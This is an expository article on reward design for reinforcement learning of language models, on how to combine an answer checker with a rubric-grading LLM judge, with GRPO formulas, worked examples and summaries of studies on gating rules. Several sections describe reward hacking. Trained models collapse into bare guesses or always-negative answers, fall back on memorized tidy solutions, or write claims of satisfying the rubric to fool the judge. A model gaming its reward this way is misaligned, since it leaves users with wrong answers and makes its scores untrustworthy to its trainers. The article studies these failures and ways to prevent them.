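# Paying rubric-judge credit only for verified correct answers

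## How a checker and a judge score a model's answers in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits the method with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

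The checker is a program that scores only the final answer, so some training runs add a judge, another language model that reads the whole response and grades its reasoning or style against a list of written criteria called a rubric. The designer must then combine the two scores into one training signal, and the method determines whether a well-written wrong answer can receive any credit. Options include adding the scores, counting the judge's score only when the checker passes the answer, and using the judge only to rank correct answers against each other.

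### Learning from a group of attempts

Most studies of this topic use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate a response's expected reward. Instead of training that network, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The group size was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

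If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The numerator compares the response with its group, and dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with different spreads on one scale. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the reward comes only at the end, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a false step in a correct solution as much as the sound steps around it.

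With a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the formula depends only on the share p of the group that is correct. A correct response gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. Training therefore pushes harder towards a correct response when correct responses are rarer. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe, uses rewards of +1 and −1, which give the same advantages as 1 and 0 because the formula cancels any constant added to every reward in the group and any positive factor that multiplies them all.

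If every response in a group earns the same reward, the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Each reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations put a small floor under the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its formula. The advantage is then exactly zero for all G responses, whether they all succeed and earn 1 or all fail and earn 0.

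Such groups make up a large part of a training run. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 mathematics problems, scoring eight responses per problem with a checker alone. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved and more groups became uniformly correct. The *DAPO* recipe discards every problem on which the responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. *DAPO* added its techniques one at a time, and this one, added last, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. Discarding a group avoids a wasted update, but the model still learns nothing from that problem.

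### What the checker sees

A checker needs a final answer it can find and compare. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model writes its mathematical answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. Nothing before the boxed answer affects the score. For competition programming, the code is run against a set of test cases.

The comparison is difficult because a program has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. *DAPO* avoided much of the difficulty by changing the problems. Where an answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a+b+c, which is an integer. Other systems use a model as a fallback. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), symbolic matching grades the mathematics problems, and a model is used only where the reference answer is a free-form description. On one set of search questions, the model checks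 the answer again when exact matching fails. A model used this way decides only whether the answer is correct, so it counts as part of the checker, though it can still make the kinds of mistakes models make.

DeepSeek's developers chose rules over learned reward models to score reasoning tasks because, in large training runs, they had seen reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

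They did add a format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning between designated tags. It has the same weight as the accuracy reward, and a wrong answer in the right format still earns it. Several later projects did something similar. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, notes that in one of them the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps, and that no rigorous ablation (a run that leaves the component out) has established its value. Under GRPO, such a bonus stops mattering once every response has the tags, because it raises all the scores in the group equally and subtracting the group's average removes it. A judge's score continues to affect training because it keeps varying from one response to the next.

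### What the judge sees

The judge receives the problem, the full response, the rubric and, in many systems, a reference solution. Tan and colleagues used a short rubric with three scores: 1 for a completely correct solution with every step shown, 0.5 for a generally correct one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors.

Rubrics can also be long and specific to a single problem. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, the last for common mistakes that a response should avoid. In one version of the method, the judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

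$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weight w_j is 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. In the other version, the judge reads all the criteria together and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The single rating gave better results overall, though the weighted sum is easier to inspect.

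Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer checker is a special case of their formula, in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can test. A longer rubric that includes "the final answer is correct" is not equivalent to a checker, because correctness is then one criterion among many and a model decides whether the response meets it.

### Why designers want both scores

A checker gives full credit to a right answer however the model reached it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines correct answers from a small model trained with rewards for correctness alone, and sorts the faulty reasoning behind them into six kinds. Some solutions tested a few cases and declared a general rule. Others reached the right number by coincidence, just as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4. In solutions with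 "Miracle Steps", the derivation fails and the correct answer then appears without support.

The researchers suspected that the model was recalling answers, so they had it answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model's solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% where they had other kinds of flaw. This is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it. Whether or not the model memorized the answers, a checker gives the shortcut the same reward as a real derivation.

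Studies disagree on how often a correct answer comes with flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning on MATH-500, a common test set of 500 problems. Mang and colleagues may have found more flaws partly because they graded more strictly. The flaw they counted most often was a neglected precondition, such as dividing by x without first ruling out x = 0, which a more lenient grader could let pass. Their sample also included harder competition problems.

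A judge is also useful because it can distinguish between responses that the checker scores the same, which provides a training signal in groups that would otherwise have none. More generally, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rewards for the reasoning are denser than rewards for the final answer, but harder to collect and easier to exploit.

### How a wrong answer earns a high judge score

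A response with a wrong final answer can score high even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose a rubric in the style of Gunjal and colleagues has three Essential criteria, two Important and two Optional, with weights that add up to 5.0. If one of the Essential criteria is the correct final answer, a response that misses it and meets everything else scores 4.0 out of 5.0, or 0.8. One way to prevent this is to assign 0 to any incorrect conclusion, as in a five-level rubric that Tan and colleagues tested. This works only if the judge notices that the conclusion is incorrect.

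Judges often fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a model grades poorly on questions it could not answer itself. Giving the judge a correct, human-written reference answer helps a great deal. With these references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more closely than the stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

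Judges also give presentation too much weight. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested language models on a Polish legal qualifying exam, the automated judge overvalued length and conventional style, and occasionally rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors one criterion at a time, using a panel of three stronger models as the reference. On medical prompts, GPT-5 wrongly credited a criterion in 4.4% of its judgments and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 37.1%. Recurring mistakes included crediting a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one, inferring a claim that the response never made, and accepting a passage on the right topic in place of the specific point. Each of these mistakes favours a fluent response that covers the expected topics.

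Training then reinforces whatever the judge overrates. When Tan and colleagues used the judge's score as the only reward, the score rose to its maximum while accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell to 2.4%. They gave the resulting model a problem that asks for all positive integers n such that n²+1 divides n!+1, where the answer is n = 1. All three sampled responses began sensibly, then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave the answer 2. The researchers believe the model had memorized a short, tidy solution that the judge rates highly, and fell back on it when stuck. This case study covers only a handful of problems, but the drop in accuracy does not depend on it. The same judge had matched human graders on 91.2% of 500 responses from the model before training, but that agreement is weak evidence of how well it scores responses that training has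 shaped to suit it.

### An example with four responses

A persuasive wrong answer is a response with a wrong final answer and a high judge score. In the following group of four, response C is the persuasive wrong answer.

| Response | Checker | Judge's score | Advantage from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | +1 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | +1 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | −1 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | −1 |

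The last column ignores the judge. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so each correct response gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Some software divides by G−1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87 and leaves their signs alone.)

A and B receive the same treatment, although the judge rates A's reasoning far higher. To make the model write more like A than like B, a designer has to include the judge's score in the calculation. But C has the same judge score as A, so could C benefit too? And what would the model learn from the judge's scores if all four responses were wrong, so that correctness alone gave each an advantage of zero?

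## Adding the judge's score to correctness

The most direct way to use both scores is to add them. Let zᵢ be 1 if the checker passes response i and 0 if it fails it, and let sᵢ be the judge's score between 0 and 1. The reward is then

$$r_i = w_P z_i + w_A s_i$$

The subscripts stand for the primary reward (correctness) and the auxiliary reward (here, the judge's score). *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses a sum of this kind as a baseline, where sᵢ is a learned reward model's average score over the reasoning steps.

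In the four-response example, suppose the designer gives correctness a weight of 0.3 and the judge a weight of 0.7.

| Response | Checker | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.93 | +1.28 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | 0.58 | +0.04 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | 0.63 | +0.21 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.14 | −1.52 |

C, the persuasive wrong answer, scores above the mean reward of 0.57, so training makes responses like C more likely. C also scores higher than B, which is correct, and has six times B's advantage. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this "advantage priority inversion," where the auxiliary reward overturns a preference that the primary reward would have set.

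With weights of 0.5 each, C's reward falls to 0.45 and the mean is 0.55. C's advantage is then −0.32, so training discourages it, but much less than with correctness alone, where its advantage is −1.

### Giving the judge a smaller weight

GRPO cancels any positive factor common to all the rewards, so only the ratio of the weights matters. Dividing by w_P gives

$$r_i = z_i + \lambda s_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{w_A}{w_P}$$

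If λ is below 1, a wrong answer earns at most λ and a correct one earns at least 1, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Weights of 0.3 for correctness and 0.7 for the judge's score don't guarantee this, because they make λ about 2.33.

A wrong answer can get a positive advantage even when every correct answer gets a higher reward, because the advantage compares each response with the group's mean. For example, a group of eight might contain one correct response with a judge score of 0.5, one wrong response with a score of 0.9, and six wrong responses with scores of 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1.25, 0.45 and six times 0.05, and their mean is 0.25. The wrong response with the 0.9 score is above the mean, so its advantage is +0.5, whereas correctness alone would have given it −0.38.

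To find when this happens, it helps to split the group's mean reward into a part from the correct responses and a part from the wrong ones, as *GDEPO* (2026) does. If p is the share of correct responses, the mean is

$$p\,(1 + \lambda\,\bar{s}_{\text{correct}}) + (1-p)\,\lambda\,\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} = p + \lambda\bar{s}$$

where s̄ is the average judge score over the whole group. A wrong response earns λsᵢ, so it gets a positive advantage when

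$$\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s}) > p$$

In the example, s̄ is 0.25 and p is 0.125, so λ would have to be below about 0.19 to keep the persuasive wrong answer's reward below the mean. The worst case is a group with one correct response, in which the judge gives 1 to a single wrong answer and 0 to everything else. The limit on λ is then 1/(G−1), which is 1/7 for a group of eight and 1/63 for a group of 64. With a weight that small, the judge's score has little effect on the differences in reward among correct answers. At λ = 1/7, two correct responses whose judge scores differ by 0.5 differ in reward by only 0.07.

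The limit also applies only when the group contains a correct response. In an all-wrong group, p is zero and any response with an above-average judge score gets a positive advantage, whatever the size of λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. If the judge gives one wrong answer 0.9 and the other seven 0.1, the first gets an advantage of +2.65 whether λ is 0.5 or 0.001.

### Why the easier reward takes over

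These calculations cover a single update. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of the same kind of sum over many updates, using a simplified model in which a policy chooses among three behaviours, two useful and one that earns nothing. Each of the two rewards is either 0 or 1.

One behaviour is a shortcut that always earns the auxiliary reward and is correct with probability η. The other is a real attempt at the problem, which earns both rewards with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1−ρ. So η measures how compatible the two rewards are.

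The first theorem covers symmetric aggregation, meaning any rule, such as an equal-weight sum, that gives the same total when the two rewards are swapped. It also requires the total to be higher with one reward than with neither, and at least as high with both as with one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the expected GRPO update eventually drives the probability of the shortcut to 1, whatever the policy's starting probabilities.

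The result holds even when real attempts almost always succeed. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, an attempt is correct 91% of the time and a shortcut only 10% of the time. But because the shortcut always receives the auxiliary reward, it still averages 1.10 under an equal-weight sum (1 for the auxiliary reward and 0.10 for correctness), while the attempt averages 1.01 (0.10 for the auxiliary reward and 0.91 for correctness).

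Shortcuts can take a long time to displace attempts. Li and colleagues computed the expected updates for this case, starting from a policy that chose attempts 45% of the time, shortcuts 5% and the useless behaviour 50%. Attempts became more common at first, but shortcuts then displaced them, reaching 99% after 10,235 updates. With other settings, this took about a million updates. A real training run of a few hundred steps could therefore end before shortcuts become dominant, although a language model can learn much faster or slower per step than this three-option policy.

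### Why no fixed weight is safe

A designer can break the symmetry by giving the auxiliary reward a smaller weight. The average rewards are then

$$\text{shortcut: } w_P\,\eta + w_A$$

$$\text{attempt: } w_P\,[\eta + (1-\eta)\rho] + w_A\,\eta$$

and the shortcut's lead is the difference between them:

$$(1-\eta)(w_A - \rho\,w_P)$$

The sum therefore favours the shortcut when w_A/w_P is greater than ρ. A ratio of 0.5 is safe when ρ is 0.7 but not when it is 0.3. Because a training set mixes easy and hard problems, a fixed ratio would have to stay below the lowest ρ in the set, which approaches zero as the problems get harder.

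This rule is exact for ordinary policy gradients and for Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. For GRPO, Li and colleagues computed the limits numerically, using groups of eight responses and rewards that no response can earn together (η = 0). The table gives the largest ratio w_A/w_P at which real attempts still win.

| ρ | Dr.GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% shortcuts |
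|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

The limit is 1 if any auxiliary weight below the correctness weight is safe, and 0 if the shortcut won at every ratio tested, down to 0.001.

Compared with the simple rule, GRPO allows a larger w_A on easy problems and a smaller one on hard problems, because it divides by the standard deviation. On an easy problem, a lone shortcut among seven successful attempts gets an advantage of −2.65, however small its shortfall in reward. On a hard problem, many groups contain no successful attempt. The only rewards in such a group are 0 and w_A, so the shortcuts get the full positive advantage however small w_A is.

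### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues propose a rule that pays the auxiliary reward only when the response is correct. They call it Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With zᵢ for correctness, aᵢ for the auxiliary reward and a positive setting γ, the reward is

$$r_i = z_i\,\frac{1 + \gamma a_i}{1 + \gamma}$$

In the main experiments, γ is 1, so a wrong response earns 0, a correct one earns 0.5, and a correct one that also meets the auxiliary goal earns 1.

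With the gate, the shortcut in the simplified model earns η on average and the attempt earns η + (1−η)ρ/(1+γ). The attempt therefore earns more whenever ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A second theorem shows that the expected GRPO update then drives the probability of the attempt to 1 from any starting point and for any positive γ. In the numerical case where training with the sum took 10,235 updates to settle on shortcuts, training with the gate settled on attempts after 395.

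When ρ is zero, the shortcut and the attempt earn the same reward under the gate, so whichever is more common at the start wins. If η is also zero, every reward is zero and the policy doesn't change. The theorem also concerns the long run, and with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.95, attempts took 1.2 million updates to win from one starting point.

TAG includes a step for choosing which reward to use as the anchor. The researchers train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, sample responses from the copy, and measure how much more probable those responses are under the copy than under the original model. The reward whose copy has moved least by this measure, per token, becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward with an easy exploit pushes the model towards responses it would almost never have produced before. In the mathematics and programming tests with the two smaller models, the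 copy trained on the auxiliary reward moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as the copy trained on correctness, so the procedure chose correctness every time. A designer who already trusts the checker can skip this step. Li and colleagues also caution that a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the designer wants.

### What happened in training

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, two small open models, for 500 steps under each rule. For mathematics, one auxiliary reward went to responses shorter than 200 tokens and another to negative final answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or, in a separate test, under 3 milliseconds, a limit that no correct program could meet. The table gives pass@4 for Qwen3-4B, the estimated chance that at least one of four attempts at a new problem is correct.

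| Auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness alone | Equal-weight sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.581 |
| Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.632 |
| Under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.595 |
| Under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 | 0.585 |

Adding the brevity reward to correctness produced a model that wrote nine tokens on average, enough to state a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model trained on the sum answered 1, while the gated version worked out the correct answer, 4. The gated Qwen3-4B averaged 175 tokens per response, compared with 310 when trained on correctness alone, and 33% of its responses were both short and correct, compared with 12%. Its pass@4 was about five percentage points lower.

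The model trained on the sum still scores higher than the untrained model, 0.220 to 0.076. But the untrained model's responses averaged 497 tokens under a limit of 512, so many were probably cut off before they reached an answer. The model trained on correctness alone is therefore a fairer comparison.

About 5% of the mathematics problems have a negative answer, but the model trained on the sum with the reward for negative answers gave a negative answer every time. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on the same sum, kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to a final accuracy of 0.044, while correctness-only training reached 0.708. Someone who had stopped the run early would have concluded that adding the rewards was harmless.

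### Lower weights and other repairs

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward at auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03. Correctness alone and the gate both reached 0.31. With the larger Qwen3-4B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 were safe for the negative-answer reward, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but training with the same weights collapsed for the brevity reward, with a pass@4 of 0.213.

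The failures at 0.1 fit the calculation for single groups. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make λ about 0.11, below the worst-case limit of 1/7 for groups of eight. Li and colleagues used groups of eight in their programming runs and in the short runs for choosing an anchor. If their main mathematics runs did too, a wrong answer could earn a positive advantage only in an all-wrong group. Such groups were common early on. Qwen3-1.7B started at 6.8% accuracy on held-out problems, and at that average at least 57% of groups of eight contain no correct response.

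Several other fixes failed. MO-GRPO, which standardizes the rewards separately before adding them, gave Qwen3-4B a pass@4 of 0.217 with the brevity reward and 0.021 with the negative-answer reward. Dr.GRPO also collapsed with both rewards. A weak penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times as strong kept the model from learning much.

One of the failed rules used the smaller of the two rewards, so wrong answers received nothing. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.219, almost the same as under the sum. Correct long solutions also received nothing, so training did not reinforce them. TAG avoids this by rewarding correctness even when the response misses the auxiliary goal.

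### Where the gate gained little

In a few settings the gate hardly improved on simpler rules. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for responses under 128 tokens, accuracy didn't collapse under the sum, because the model learned to reason within the limit. It was between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.627 under the gate and 0.766 when only correctness was rewarded. On these easier problems, rewarding short responses lowered accuracy more than using the sum instead of the gate did.

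Llama-3.2-3B was a different kind of exception on a harder set of problems. Training with the sum again reduced its responses to bare guesses, with a median length of eight tokens, but its accuracy was 0.172, compared with 0.179 for the gate and 0.201 for correctness alone. The model solved so few of these problems that guessing scored almost as well, so the collapse would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

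Wrong answers also changed under the gate, even though they received no reward. After gated training with the brevity reward, 39% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were both short and wrong, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. This is probably because the length of a response is set before it is clear whether the answer will be right, so rewarding brevity on problems the model can solve also shortens its responses to those it can't. The share of short wrong answers stayed between 30% and 45% when γ was varied between 0.25 and 4.

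### From brevity to a judge's score

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were simple programmatic tests of length, sign and running time, not judges' scores. Li and colleagues chose these tests so that they would know in advance whether a correct response could pass. A nine-token guess always meets a length limit, but a judge that reads the reasoning may well mark it down.

The model's arithmetic extends to a graded score. Suppose shortcuts are correct with probability p₁ and get an average judge score of s₁, while real attempts have p₂ and s₂. The shortcut has the higher average reward when

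$$\lambda\,(s_1 - s_2) > p_2 - p_1$$

If the judge scores real attempts at least as highly as shortcuts, and attempts are more often correct, then attempts earn a higher average reward for any positive λ. If the judge scores shortcuts 0.3 higher on average, attempts keep that advantage only while λ is below the difference in accuracy divided by 0.3. That limit is 1 when attempts are correct 30 percentage points more often, but only about 0.17 when the difference is 5 points, as it might be on a hard problem.

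A judge can strongly favor shortcuts. When Tan and colleagues used the judge's score as the only reward, accuracy collapsed. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes another exploit, in which a response can get a high score from the judge by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and phrase, then had Qwen3-32B regrade the responses, telling it to ignore the claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion it credited. The average score had been 0.83 under the original judge, and the regrading accounted for most of the fall in score.

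Generous grading alone does not distort the sum of the judge's score and correctness. After 600 steps of one run in *OPD Before RL*, all eight responses had full rubric marks in 41.2% of groups. Adding those scores to correctness would not change how responses within those groups compare, just as a format bonus that every response earns would not. The risk of distortion is greater earlier in training, when only some responses contain the exploit and the judge still scores them above the rest.

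In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward was a score for overlap with the reference answer, plus a bonus for wording found in the retrieved passages, minus penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302, and doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent another collapse.

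Verma then multiplied the bonus and penalties by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and grows with the overlap score. A later run without this factor did not collapse but performed worse. A run rewarded only for answer overlap collapsed and made needless searches, so the extra rewards were useful. The measured fall in accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, differed by about as much (30.8% and 23.1%). A program computed all five parts from the transcript, so none of them was a judge's score here either.

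### When adding does little harm

Adding an auxiliary reward to correctness is safer when the auxiliary reward is hard to earn without making progress on the problem. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school word problems with a process reward equal to the share of the model's calculation steps that matched a reference solution. They added this to the correctness reward using three pairs of weights, each summing to 1.

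| Weight on steps | Weight on correctness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, λ is 9, far above the limit that keeps every correct answer scoring higher than every incorrect one, yet accuracy was more than seven points higher than with correctness alone. The steps of a reference solution lead to the answer, so a response that matches most of them is usually close to solving the problem. The drop at a weight of 0.1 is harder to explain. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflict, but there is only one accuracy figure per setting, so the drop could also be variation between runs. The run on steps alone had the highest accuracy but the least coherent reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared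 with 60% for the run with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

*OASES* (2026) ties the added reward more directly to the outcome by rewarding each step a search agent takes for how much it improves the expected final result. On questions that require several searches, giving this reward a positive weight consistently beat giving it a weight of zero. The best weight was 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters but 0.2 for one with 14 billion.

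*SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) added a real judge's score to correctness. GPT-5-mini graded each part of a solution from 0 to 3, and the training reward weighted this score at 0.3 and the final answer at 0.7. Before grading, a smaller model matched each part to one of several hundred templates for common reasoning skills, each with its own rubric. The rubric for drawing a conclusion from bounds gives 3 to a rigorous conclusion and 0 to a wrong or premature one, and it lists typical mistakes with the score for each. A fluent wrong answer is less likely to score well on such a rubric than on a general question about reasoning quality. Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 43.3% to 63.3%. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it shows that accuracy can improve when a judge's score is added to the reward, but not that adding the score works better than gating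 it on correctness.

*Rubric as Reward*, a workshop paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, uses a rubric with five separately weighted criteria for logical reasoning. A program can test three of them: whether the answer is correct, whether each step is valid according to Z3 (a tool that checks logical formulas), and whether the response has the right format. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, require judgment.

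The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 hard logic problems. Rewards that kept the machine-checked criteria separate gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, beating both a single composite of the same checks and the baseline, the latter by 6.6 percentage points, or about 11 problems. Conditions with almost identical accuracy differed substantially on the other criteria. Training tended to improve what a program could verify while the judged qualities got worse, a loss the paper calls an "optimization tax".

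## Paying the judge's score only for correct answers

A hard gate counts the judge's score toward the reward only when the checker passes the response. In the four-response example, the judge gives C 0.9, but C's final answer is wrong, so the score adds nothing to its reward. Designers either multiply the correctness reward by the judge's score or add the score as a bonus on top of full credit for correctness. The choice matters little for C but a lot for B, which is correct but gets a low score from the judge.

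### The product and the floor

The product form multiplies correctness by the judge's score:

$$r_i = z_i s_i$$

The floor form pays full credit for a correct answer and adds the judge's score as a bonus with weight λ:

$$r_i = z_i\,(1 + \lambda s_i)$$

The table applies both to the example, with λ = 1.

| Response | Checker | Judge's score | Product: reward | Product: advantage | Floor: reward | Floor: advantage |
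|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.55 | 1.9 | +1.27 |
| B | correct | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.20 | 1.4 | +0.68 |
| C | wrong | 0.9 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.98 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.98 |

C now gets the same negative advantage as D, whereas its advantage under the equal-weight sum was only −0.32. B's advantage was +1 with correctness alone. The floor form keeps most of that, but the product leaves B's reward barely above the mean of 0.325.

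Li, Woo and colleagues proposed a floor form called Trust-Anchored Gating. Its reward is the formula above with γ in place of λ, divided by 1+γ, and GRPO cancels the divisor. As γ grows, the credit for correctness becomes negligible next to the bonus, and the floor form approaches the product. The theorem in favour of gating covers any finite γ but not this limit. In the simplified model, real attempts and shortcuts earn the same average reward under the product.

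The failure of their "smaller reward" rule shows the practical effect. When both rewards are 0 or 1, the smaller of the two equals their product, so the rule was a product gate. It gave no reward for correct solutions that were too long. A judge's score is usually less severe than a length test that most correct solutions fail. If the judge never scores a correct answer below 0.5, a correct answer always receives at least half of the maximum reward under the product rule.

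### When training discourages a correct answer

Under the product, B's reward is below the group's mean whenever its judge score b is below 0.3, because the mean is (0.9 + b)/4. At a score of 0.2, B's advantage is −0.20, so training makes B less likely even though it is correct.

In a group of G responses, the threshold is the sum of the other correct responses' judge scores divided by G−1. In a group of eight, the threshold is about 0.13 if only one other response is correct and it scores 0.9, and it is 0.9 if all seven others are correct and each scores 0.9.

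On a problem that the model rarely solves, the floor form always reinforces a correct response. With λ = 1, the worst case is a correct response that scores 0 while every other correct response scores 1. Its reward is 1, and if k of the G responses in the group are correct, the mean reward is (2k−1)/G. This mean exceeds 1 only when more than half of the group is correct.

If every response is correct and the judge's scores differ, some correct answers must fall below average under either form. This teaches the model which correct answers to prefer in groups where correctness alone would give no training signal. A small λ limits the judge's influence in mixed groups but not in groups where every response passes, because λ cancels there as it does in an all-wrong group. If the judge gives four correct answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the first gets an advantage of +1.41 and the last −1.41, whether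 λ is 1 or 0.01. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a bonus that depends on agreement with the majority answer, and notes that a unanimous group can be unanimously wrong.

*GDEPO* proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage when the reward adds other components to correctness. If the correct responses have a lower average total reward than the whole group, at least one of them must be below the group's mean. With a weight of α on correctness and auxiliary weights that sum to 1, the correct responses average less when the wrong responses' average auxiliary reward exceeds theirs by more than α.

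This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although the paper presents it as both. In the earlier sum with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, lowering B's judge score from 0.4 to 0.3 gives B a reward of 0.51. The group's mean is 0.55, so B's advantage is negative, even though the two correct responses average 0.72. A single low judge score can therefore give a correct answer a negative advantage, so this can happen more often than the condition implies.

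In the paper's remedy, equal-right advantage, correctness sets the advantage's sign and the auxiliary rewards set its size. The method rescales the auxiliary score within the group to a value Ŝ between 0 and 1. A correct response gets an advantage of Ŝ, and a wrong one gets −(1−Ŝ). The method applies this rule to problems with a low pass rate and uses ordinary GRPO on the rest. In the four-response example, A would get +1, B +0.29, C 0 and D −1. The rule never reinforces a persuasive wrong answer, but it doesn't discourage C, whereas both hard gates do.

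The experiments used Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model that writes proofs for the Lean proof checker, with auxiliary rewards for short and unrepetitive output. The results are averages over ten runs.

| Reward | MiniF2F pass rate | MiniF2F tokens per proof | PutnamBench problems solved (of 644) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 |
| Sum of all rewards | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 |
| Equal-right advantage | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 |

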